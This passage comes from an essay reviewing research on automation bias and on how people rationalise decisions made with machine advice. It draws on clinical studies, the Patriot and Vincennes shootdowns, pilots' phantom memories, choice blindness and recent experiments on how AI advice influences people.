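In the second experiment, with 904 participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a different problem, which they call selective adherence. Participants followed a prediction more often when it matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. An official who did this might override the algorithm often enough to look independent but still accept its mistakes about one minority.

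The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that civil servants had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes when handling childcare benefits. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because civil servants may differ from the earlier participants in other ways.

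The best evidence that operators can catch a machine's errors in real work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and a program shows them a risk score for each report. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the program should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

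These workers could notice that a score made no sense for a family without knowing about the fault, because they had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records. They followed wrong scores less often than right ones, but the study does not show that they caught every wrong score, and some of their overrides of correct scores may have been mistakes.

Physicians can also gain too little from good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access must have left much of its potential help unused, whether because they did not ask the right questions or did not accept the answers. This fits the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that radiologists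 gave AI predictions too little weight.

The pathologists also resisted the AI's advice, rarely switching to its side of the 25% threshold. Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept a contradicting suggestion, whether or not it was correct. This reluctance prevents some commission errors, but it also leads people to reject correct advice, which researchers will miss if they count only the errors people copied from the AI.

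### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that these were two of the 11 times US Patriot units fired on a target, or 18%. Hawley is a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Army's review of the shootdowns. The 18% leaves out every false alarm on which a crew chose not to fire, so it is not a rate of automation bias.

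The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot crew came to fire on the Tornado. A symbol on the crew's radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

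Neither the Patriot crew nor the Tornado's crew knew that the Tornado's transponder had a fault. The Patriot crew also lacked other evidence that might have saved the aircraft. Their battery did not have the codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a limited picture of the airspace.

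The crew also followed their doctrine. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the British inquiry found that they had followed the rules for self-defence. US Central Command found no negligence either, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry identified eight contributory factors. One was that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado matched these criteria as it began its descent.

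After the Tornado was lost, commanders apparently wanted a second check before the system fired again. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how units put their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion, ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F/A-18.

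According to the AI Incident Database, Central Command attributed more of the error to people. It said a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the coordination centre, which then wrongly labelled the jet's flight path as a missile track.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the shootdowns as automation bias that the Army had built into its organisation. Army guidance made automatic mode the default, training consisted of rote drills, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged trust. The paper adds that in some incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

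In 2007 Hawley, too, described automation bias among Patriot operators, but he traced it to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft. The Army did not fully fix this in the software, and operators' training did not cover it, so crews could not allow for it.

The Tornado case fits the usual definition of automation bias poorly. The missing reply seemed to confirm what the screen showed, and the crew could not easily obtain the evidence that contradicted it. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, according to the inquiry. But the crew believed that a missile was a minute away, so waiting seemed to risk their lives.

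In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director did not accept a recommendation to fire. The standby setting had required a person to act before any launch, and he didn't realise that his order removed this protection. From then on the system would fire unless someone stopped it. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought he had enough evidence to end the engagement after the launch. Hawley called this hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. The dispute is about what the director could have noticed and understood while the missile was in flight, and outsiders can't settle it because the board's reports are classified.

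### What the error rates depend on

How often advice is wrong affects both the number of errors and how people behave. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists graded about 71% of the last 40 images correctly, counting both right and wrong suggestions. If only 2 of the 40 suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, they would have graded about 80% correctly. But they might have behaved differently, since Manzey and colleagues found that people who have never seen an aid fail are more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis from it. Rarer mistakes may therefore do less harm overall, although each one is more likely to get past the operator.

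AI can mislead radiologists in an experiment and still help them in practice. Sánchez reports a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening with almost 106,000 participants, in which radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. The AI may have caused radiologists to miss some cancers, but it helped them find more than it made them miss.

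Expertise reduces errors from wrong AI advice but doesn't eliminate them. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists graded the image correctly more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those images wrong. More experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1, and each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15 years, lowered it by 0.06. The scale is flawed because it counts any change from the first estimate as some reliance, even a change away from the AI's figure. Relying less is also an advantage only when the advice is bad.

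Time pressure had mixed effects. The pathologists had a ten-second countdown for half the images, and their average reliance on the AI was 0.54 with it and 0.48 without it. But they made 19 automation-bias errors in each condition. The errors under time pressure were larger, averaging 28 percentage points from the true value instead of 19, but with so few cases this could be chance. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually feel hurried because they have many cases, which may affect them differently from a clock on the screen.

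People do not always check advice, even when checking is easy. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions, although the gauges were on the same screen. The hotline staff in Pennsylvania had to gather information about the family anyway, so they already had something to compare with the score when they decided. Information that people have to gather anyway may be a better safeguard than a source they consult only when they suspect an error.

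Small financial stakes reduce reliance on AI advice somewhat. In one of their film experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants ten cents for each correct answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this before every question. Among people who could consult the AI, the share of declined questions rose from 2% to 8%, and the share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3. Answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%, so the group would have earned more by declining every question.

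Experiments with ten cents at stake don't reproduce the risk to a patient's health or a physician's career. Studies of real decisions have realistic stakes, but researchers usually can't tell which advice was wrong at the time. In the child-welfare study, they could tell only because a technical fault let them compare the score staff saw with the one they should have seen.

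## What retrospective rationalisation is

When a decision made with a machine's advice goes wrong, investigators usually have to ask the operator why they made it. The answer may be a retrospective rationalisation, which is an explanation, given afterwards, that attributes the decision to reasons that did not produce it.

The physician in the earlier example orders a biopsy because software flagged the scan, then gives a faint shadow as her reason. If she noticed the shadow only after ordering the biopsy, her account meets all three conditions, even if the shadow is real and the biopsy was the right decision.

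The timing matters because people can also talk themselves into a decision beforehand. A clerk who wants to go home may persuade himself that the computer's category fits a jobseeker, and then accept it. His reasoning is poor, but it helped produce the decision.

We can test whether a reason helped to produce a decision by asking whether the person would have decided differently without it. The same test applies to a machine's advice. It works in most cases, but not when someone had two reasons that were each enough on their own.

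### Lies, gaps in memory and justifications

If the physician remembers that she simply followed the flag, and mentions the shadow to look more careful, she is lying. The three conditions, read literally, would cover her too, because they concern what she says and not what she believes. So the third condition has to mean that she offers her reasons sincerely. Sincere rationalisation is a form of confabulation, which means giving a false account of one's own reasons or memories without intending to deceive. Confabulation is broader because it also includes false memories, such as an operator's memory of a warning that no instrument displayed.

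A lie can turn into a rationalisation. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) describes a theory that people deceive others better once they have convinced themselves. If the theory is right, a physician may come to believe a story she first told to protect herself.

An honest account can also be incomplete. The physician might say that she ordered the biopsy because of the flag and forget that she was also tired and wanted to move on. This is not rationalisation, because the flag did contribute to her decision.

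A justification concerns only whether the decision was right, so it can be true regardless of when the physician noticed the shadow. A physician can fill in a box marked "reason for decision" with either a justification or an account of what caused the decision. A reviewer needs the justification to judge whether the patient got the right care, and the cause to judge whether the physician is checking the machine.

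### The argument against trusting sincere accounts

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) make the best-known argument in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They claim that people lack direct access to many causes of their judgements. When asked to explain a judgement, people answer with a plausible theory of what causes such judgements. That theory fits the case only some of the time, so a sincere account is weak evidence of the actual cause.

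A person's account of why they made a decision is weaker evidence the more often people give the same account when it is false. In a made-up example, 90% of physicians who acted on a shadow mention it afterwards, and so do 60% of physicians who acted only on the AI's flag. If the two groups are equally large, the chance that a physician who mentions a shadow acted on it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, compared with 50% before she gave her account.

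### Do people know what influenced them?

Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

They also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and set one cord swinging, as if by accident. They typically then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questions. Some people had first seen a different hint that Maier knew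 to be useless, and all of them credited the useless one.

The stockings study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, notes that choosing the best of four identical pairs is impossible, so giving and defending an implausible answer might be a reasonable response to a psychologist who asks for one. Each shopper also saw only one arrangement, and the effect of position is visible only across many shoppers. Nisbett and Wilson themselves acknowledged that people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly.

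Another of their studies shows how hard it is to prove that any one person is wrong about their reasons. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then asked them to name things such as a detergent. The word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Hardly any students gave the word pairs as a reason, and said instead, for example, that their mother used Tide. But if 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of the students who gave it were not influenced by the word pairs, and their explanations may have been correct.

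The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports in the 1980s by distinguishing between kinds of report. People who think aloud while they work mostly report what they are attending to at that moment, and these reports can be good data. When people are asked later why they did something, the answer often depends on information they never attended to, so they have to infer it. On this view, the shoppers answered badly because the question was a bad one, and their answers don't show that people know little about their own thinking.

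Nisbett and Wilson agree that people know a lot about what they noticed, felt and intended, and allow that someone might report more accurately if an experimenter interrupted them in the middle of a judgement. But they claim that people have too little access to their own thinking to report accurately on a particular influence, even seconds or minutes later. A physician may therefore know that she looked at the scan before the flag appeared, but not how much the flag changed her reading of it.

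Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, raise a different objection, that researchers have often used inadequate tests to conclude that people were unaware of an influence. A vague question, or one asked too late, can miss something a person knew at the time. In experiments from the 1950s, for example, an experimenter said "good" whenever a participant used a certain kind of word, such as a plural noun, and participants began to use more of them. Early researchers reported that participants had not noticed the link. Later researchers questioned participants more thoroughly and found that everyone who had learned the pattern knew about it. But thorough questions can also suggest a link that the person had not noticed.

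In published replies, Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept the criticism of the tests but think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, also want better tests but think scepticism about unconscious processes is unwarranted.

This dispute matters less to someone reading an operator's account than to a psychologist. The operator may leave out the machine's influence because she never noticed it, because she has forgotten it, or because nobody asked the right question. Her account is misleading in all three cases, but a better question would have corrected it only in the last.

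### Plausible theories

The best evidence that people answer "why" questions with theories comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, which Nisbett and Wilson report. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each factor influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, predicted how such factors would influence them.

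| Rating | Correlation between readers' reports and the actual influences | Correlation between readers' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers explained their intelligence ratings very accurately and their other three ratings very badly. In all four cases, their explanations closely matched the guesses of people who had made no judgement. Both groups seem to have drawn on the same common beliefs, which happen to be right about intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

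Each correlation in the experiment is based on only five influences, so the low correlations are imprecise. The figures are also group averages, which can hide individual readers who knew exactly what had influenced them.

Professionals may do better than this. Nisbett and Wilson review studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, most of which found at least some match between the factors participants said they relied on and the factors that predicted their judgements. Both professions learn explicit rules about what to weigh, so their members can give a fairly accurate account of their judgements by reciting the rules. Anyone who reviews a file will be satisfied if the account is right, even though it doesn't come from introspection.

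It is less clear how these findings apply to a machine's advice. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people report an influence correctly when it is noticeable, it is a plausible cause, and there are few other plausible causes. A flag on a screen is noticeable and plausible, so we shouldn't expect physicians to overlook it the way shoppers overlooked the position of the stockings. However, a scan usually contains other plausible reasons for the decision, and physicians are trained to cite those.

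People probably find it harder to report how strongly something influenced them than whether it did. In another study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, 60 students estimated how people had behaved on average in three experiments, and some of them first learned how one participant had behaved. This information strongly affected their estimates for some experiments and not at all for others, but the students reported relying on it moderately in every case. The pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment, whose estimates moved almost halfway towards the AI's figure, might also have struggled to say how far it moved them. That is only a guess, because none of these older studies involved advice from a machine.

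### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show that a particular person's explanation was false. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

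People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. The figure rose to no more than 26% when Johansson and colleagues also counted everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed more often than people with two or five seconds, but making the two faces less similar made no difference. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped "choice blindness". People often go on to give reasons for the choice they did not make.

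Some of those reasons were certainly false, because they referred to a feature that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose the face for its dark hair. Other participants gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in their hand was solemn. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between these explanations and those given for unswapped photographs.

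Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented the method as a way to resume Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many researchers had cited but no research programme had continued. One objection to the method is that participants might have noticed the swap and been too polite to say so, although Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the interviews afterwards ruled this out. A stricter test would probably also have recorded more detections. Johansson and colleagues concede this and have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them, but say that they wanted to study an ordinary choice in which people have no reason to be suspicious.

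The choices were also unimportant, because the experimenters had roughly matched the faces for attractiveness and nothing depended on which one a person picked. A physician who had decided against ordering a biopsy would presumably notice if the file recorded that she had ordered one.

More basically, the trick gives people a false belief about what they chose. Someone who believes they picked this face can sensibly look at it and infer what they must have liked. This doesn't show that people invent reasons when nobody has deceived them. Nor can the experiment establish the radical view, mentioned by Johansson and colleagues, that confabulation is the norm and truthful reports are the exception. Operators usually know what they decided, so a swapped choice is a poor model for most work with machine advice, though researchers have since tested choice blindness with AI feedback.

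The experiment does show that a listener can't recognise a false account by how confident or detailed it is. An investigator who believes a physician because she describes the shadow vividly is relying on a sign that didn't help distinguish true explanations from false ones in the experiment. This would be a problem even if most people usually knew their own reasons well.

### Cognitive dissonance as a motive

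The errors described so far can occur without any wish to look good. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, distinguish such limits on self-knowledge from motives that keep people from knowing themselves. Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance describes a motive for rationalisation. People find it unpleasant when their beliefs or desires clash with what they have done. They can't undo the act, so they change the belief or the desire to fit it.

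In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith paid students to tell another person that a boring task was enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to say something untrue, while those paid $1 felt better if they believed what they had said.

People rarely recognise this process in themselves. Nisbett and Wilson quote the dissonance researcher Elliot Aronson, who sometimes explained the theory to his participants at the end of an experiment. The participants typically found it very plausible and thought that other people had probably reasoned that way, but that they had not.

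Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that people work out their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an observer would, and that no discomfort is needed. Cushman thinks this is partly right, but objects that experiments have detected the discomfort. He adds that people who have chosen an object are more likely to choose it again later, so their preference seems to have really changed.

Stafford argues that these changes are small. The difference in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment was 1.40 points, or about 13% of an 11-point scale. In a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm, people chose between two household items they had rated about equally, and their ratings then changed by about 0.9 points on an 8-point scale.

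Festinger and Carlsmith's difference can also be measured in standard deviations instead of as a share of the scale. With 20 students in each group and the test result that Stafford quotes, it is about 0.7 standard deviations, which psychologists normally call medium to large. Brehm's result has a different weakness, because someone who rates a toaster and a radio equally and then picks the toaster may have liked it slightly better all along. The later ratings could therefore partly reflect a preference that the first ratings did not capture.

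A 2010 experiment by Sharot and colleagues avoided this by tricking people into believing they had chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. People came to prefer the one they thought they had chosen, but Stafford calculates that the average change was only about 0.07 points on a 6-point scale. The design that best isolates the effect of choosing therefore found a very small effect, perhaps because people care little about a choice they don't remember making.

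An operator may have more reason to protect their self-image than a participant who has picked a holiday. A physician who thinks of herself as careful but has just accepted an AI's flag without looking closely has a motive to believe that the scan looked suspicious. These experiments measured ratings of dull tasks and consumer goods, so they do not show that this happens often.

### Cushman's defence of rationalisation

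Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, describes rationalisation as ordinary reasoning run backwards. When people reason, they use their beliefs and desires to work out what to do, but when they rationalise, they have already acted, and they construct beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, which they often then adopt. Cushman asks why people would have evolved to do this if it only added to their errors.

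Cushman points out that people act on instincts, habits and social norms as well as reasons, and that evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences to be useful on the whole. An act can therefore reflect information that the person has never put into words, and rationalising makes that information available for later reasoning. Rationalising would be harmful if people acted only on good reasons or by mistake.

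Cushman's example is a taboo in Fiji against eating certain seafood during pregnancy or while nursing. Most of these foods are toxic, but the women who avoid them are mostly following the norm. A mother looking for a reason for her behaviour might conclude that the fish is dangerous. She would be wrong about why she avoided it but right about the fish, and she could now work out that she shouldn't feed it to her baby either. Cushman calls such an explanation a useful fiction.

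People could still invent absurd reasons, so he suggests that they do something like Bayesian inference:

*P*(belief | act) ∝ *P*(act | belief) × *P*(belief)

A belief is a good candidate if it would explain the act and was already likely. Someone who jumps back from a snake could explain the jump by a belief that snakes bite or a belief that they shoot crossbows, but only the first fits with what she knows about animals.

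Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020), in *The rationale of rationalization*, broadly accept the phrase "useful fiction" but find it ambiguous, partly because philosophers disagree about whether beliefs and desires are real or just convenient fictions. If all talk of beliefs is fiction, it is unclear what makes a rationalisation especially fictional. Stafford's doubts about the size of the effects also raise a problem for the defence, because rationalising can't pass on much information if it changes people's beliefs only slightly. He grants, though, that a theory like Cushman's might help researchers find stronger cases.

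Even if Cushman's defence of rationalisation succeeds, it doesn't make people's accounts of their decisions any more reliable. Cushman defends rationalisation for its effect on later decisions and accepts that it misdescribes the earlier one, which is the decision an investigator wants to know about.

The benefit is also doubtful when the act came from following a machine. If the machine is usually right, a physician who infers from her own biopsy order that the scan was suspicious will usually be right too. But she now remembers the machine's flag as her own observation. If she later treats the two as independent, she counts the same evidence twice. If the machine was wrong, she may learn to see harmless shadows as signs of disease.

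### A good reason found too late

Suppose a physician orders a biopsy because an AI system flagged a scan, then looks at the scan again and finds a shadow that would have justified the biopsy without the flag. If she says she ordered the biopsy because of the shadow, she is rationalising, since a reason she found later can't have produced the decision, however good it is. She could avoid the error by saying that she acted on the flag and that the shadow supports the decision.

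She might instead say, "I would have ordered it anyway." This claim about what would have happened without the machine may be true. But the flag could have shown her where to look, and without it she might have missed the shadow.

Her memory of what she thought before the flag may not settle the matter either. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who recorded high-school students' opinions about busing children to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, another student, who was well prepared, argued against whatever view the group held. Most of the students who had supported busing now opposed it. The experimenters asked them to recall their original opinion and warned that they would check the answer. On average, these students remembered having opposed busing from the start. A physician who changed her mind because of the machine's advice might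 similarly remember having been suspicious all along.

The case is different if she finds the shadow before she signs the order. Perhaps the flag inclined her towards a biopsy and she then searched the scan for support. The shadow helped to produce the decision, and she can honestly cite it, if she would have dropped the plan on finding nothing, but not if she would have signed anyway. If she finds it only after signing, she can usually still cancel the biopsy, so the shadow may be her real reason for letting the order stand.

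In the last version she sees both the shadow and the flag before she decides, and either alone would have led her to order the biopsy. If a reason matters only when she would have decided differently without it, then neither mattered, which can't be right. It seems better to say that both produced the decision, because she took both into account and each was enough. If she mentions only the shadow, her account is incomplete but she hasn't rationalised. Her note in the file could still be identical to one by a physician who found the shadow a day after deciding.

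## What people misremember and misreport after deciding with a machine

Researchers need a separate record of what an operator saw and did to show that the operator's account is false. Few experiments on machine advice both keep such a record and ask people for their reasons. The most direct evidence comes from professional pilots. The newer studies of AI recruited members of the public, mostly online, and gave them low-stakes choices.

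### Signs of a fire that no instrument displayed

In a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick, pilots flew a part-task simulation, which reproduces some of a pilot's work but not a whole flight. The automated system gave a false warning of an engine fire, without the other signs that would normally accompany one. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots later justified shutting the engine down by saying they "remembered" several indicators that had confirmed the fire, although the simulator had never displayed them.

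The missing signs were evidence against a fire, so a pilot who shut down the engine without checking for them had made a commission error. But the pilots remembered the instruments agreeing with the warning, which made the shutdown look like a careful decision. Mosier calls this phantom memory. An investigator who had only the pilots' statements might look for a fault in the fire sensors and never ask whether the pilots had checked the warning.

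Mosier's article shows that trained professionals can have phantom memories after following a machine. It does not give the number of pilots who misremembered, so it does not show how common these memories are.

The effect also appeared in a 2001 study of two-person crews by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues. Two pilots with similar training expect a fire to produce the same signs, so the second may repeat the first's mistake instead of correcting it, even though both sit in front of the same instruments. Their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right.

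Mosier attributes some of this to experience. Pilots learn which readings belong together, and experienced pilots may see what they expect instead of what is there. On this explanation, they could make the mistake without wanting to look good. The explanation also doesn't establish when the mistake happens, which affects whether it counts as rationalisation.

Suppose a pilot receives a fire warning, wrongly believes that a second indicator also shows a fire, and shuts down the engine for that reason. Her later account misdescribes the panel but correctly gives her reason for acting, so she is not rationalising. If she acts on the warning alone and only later comes to remember the second indicator, she is rationalising. The simulator's records show what was on the panel but not what the pilot thought she saw, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

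An experimenter could help tell whether pilots misread the panel or misremembered it later by stopping the simulation at the shutdown and asking which indicators were on. Pilots who had misread the panel would already name the wrong ones. If pilots answered correctly then but wrongly an hour later, their memory must have changed in between. Without such a test, the 1998 result shows that pilots misremembered the evidence, but rationalisation is only one possible explanation.

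Two of Mosier's other studies bear on how much to trust pilots' accounts. In a 2007 study, pilots who had to diagnose a problem quickly searched for information less thoroughly and missed relevant evidence. That leaves more for them to fill in from what they expect, although Mosier's summary of the study covers the accuracy of their diagnoses, not their memories. In a 2004 study, Jacobson and Mosier analysed pilots' written incident reports and found that pilots were more likely to describe checking and cross-checking their instruments when the problem was with equipment. They may well have done so, but a pilot who remembers confirming signs that never appeared would presumably also report having checked them, so phantom memories could make pilots seem more careful than they were.

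### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. Several crew members later told Navy investigators that the aircraft had been descending towards the ship, but data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system showed that it had been climbing.

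The system had the correct altitude, but people came to believe something else, so this was not a case of a crew following wrong advice from a machine. The investigators thought stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a part. They used the term "scenario fulfillment" for fitting the evidence to an attack the crew already expected.

This resembles Mosier's explanation of phantom memory, and the case has the same ambiguity. The recordings show what the system measured, but not what each crewman read on his display or heard from the others. A man who misread the altitude before the launch would have told the investigators that the aircraft was descending, and so would a man who read it correctly but misremembered it after learning that the ship had destroyed an airliner. By then the crew had a strong motive to remember a threat, and they had also had time to hear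 each other's accounts.

Some crew members recalled hearing someone call out falling altitudes before the captain fired. If they were right, at least part of the mistake came before the decision and helped cause it. Anyone who acted on that report was giving his real reason when he later mentioned the descent. But this evidence, too, depends partly on memory. The case shows that several professionals can give the same false description of what a machine displayed, though we can't tell from it how much of the error was misperception and how much was later reconstruction.

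### Underestimating what the machine contributed

A person can remember the machine's advice accurately and still misjudge how much it affected the decision. A 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues examined this with moral advice from an early version of ChatGPT. People tended to follow the advice but underestimated its influence and believed they had decided independently, according to *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026).

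The error here is unrecognised influence. It becomes rationalisation only if people also give other reasons that did not produce the decision. Unrecognised influence is easier to prove for a group than for one person, as with the word pairs in Nisbett and Wilson's study.

Venerina and colleagues ran their own experiment with 165 paid participants, who answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some heard answers from what they believed was an AI system, with or without a short justification, but a human assistant was actually playing recorded messages in a synthesised voice. Others heard six people give the same answers on a video call. All participants answered aloud and then wrote their answers on a form. Spoken and written answers differed 56% of the time among those who heard other people, compared with 2.6% among those who heard the supposed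 AI give reasons and 0.8% among those who heard it give none.

Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's arguments changed people's minds, whereas the group only made them conform in public. But people who ignored the AI would also have said and written the same thing. Their measure of conformity doesn't settle this either, because their description of it is contradictory. They say it counts answers close to the control group's as conformity, although they scripted the AI to disagree with the control group.

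One of the participants interviewed, who had heard the AI's reasons, said, "I felt that the authorship was mine", but admitted that there had been "something of a hint". That seems a fair description. If someone hears an argument, finds it convincing and acts on it, the decision can be their own even though a machine supplied the argument. They would be mistaken only if they denied that the argument had made a difference.

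### AI summaries and customer reviews

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, compared people's opinions of AI summaries with how much the summaries changed their ratings. They asked 278 people, recruited online in the United States, to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first rated each product from its description. They rated it again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers edited the summaries so that each was clearly positive or clearly negative.

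They measured a source's influence as the change in a participant's rating just after reading it, counted as positive if the rating moved in the direction the source suggested:

influence = (rating after − rating before) × *v*

Here *v* is +1 for a positive source and −1 for a negative one. The summaries moved people's attitude to a product by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale.

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it influenced them more than the reviews did in about 27–28%. They overrated the summary, ranking it above the reviews when the reviews had influenced them more, in only about 5% of cases.

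The true gap may be even larger. Wang and colleagues also report that in about 28% of cases people ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more. If that is right, these mismatches make up practically all the cases in which the summary had more influence, and people almost never recognised that it did. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that people tended to rank a source higher when it had influenced them more, so the summary was probably the more influential source in more than 28% of cases.

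A larger difficulty is that helpfulness and influence are different. A shopper may know that a summary changed her mind and still find the reviews more helpful because they describe a broken shutter in detail.

The order of the sources also affects the measure. Suppose a participant rates a camera 3 out of 5 from its description, raises this to 5 after a positive summary, and stays at 5 after four positive reviews. The formula gives the summary two points and the reviews none. But the reviews might have raised her rating to 5 if she had read them first. If she then ranks the reviews as more helpful, she has not misjudged her own thinking. Cases where the summary and the reviews disagreed would give a clearer test, because the second source could then change the rating.

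The participants also had some insight into what had influenced them. The sources they ranked higher tended to have moved them more, but the correlations were modest (0.22 to 0.25 in strength) and about the same for summaries and reviews. Wang and colleagues had not planned the comparison and describe it as exploratory. It suggests that some influence went unrecognised, but people did not have to give reasons for their ratings when ranking the sources, so it can't show that they invented any.

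### Investors who noticed the influence

People sometimes notice when an AI system has influenced them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people recruited online ranked three pharmaceutical companies as investments, discussed them with an AI system, and ranked them again. All the participants had invested in shares, but they were not a sample of professional investors. The companies were real, but the researchers hid their names, and the evidence supported more than one ranking. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned regardless of the participant's own.

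For half the participants, the AI fitted its arguments to their personal circumstances and values. It used the same evidence and advocated its assigned ranking in the same way as for the others. Of the people who received personalised arguments, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of those who did not, and the changes tended to bring people closer to the AI's ranking. Those who received personalised arguments also reported feeling more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, intelligent or trustworthy.

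This is evidence against the idea that people generally fail to notice AI influence, though the conditions made it easy to notice. Participants had talked with the AI for several minutes, the screen had shown their first ranking next to the AI's, and the conversation was still visible when they ranked the companies again. Rahman and colleagues also asked directly about influence, while Wang and colleagues asked which source was helpful.

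The two results are compatible because people can notice that advice influenced them and still misjudge how much. The investors' reports differed between the groups in the right direction, but we can't tell from that whether an investor who reported a moderate influence was right about its size.

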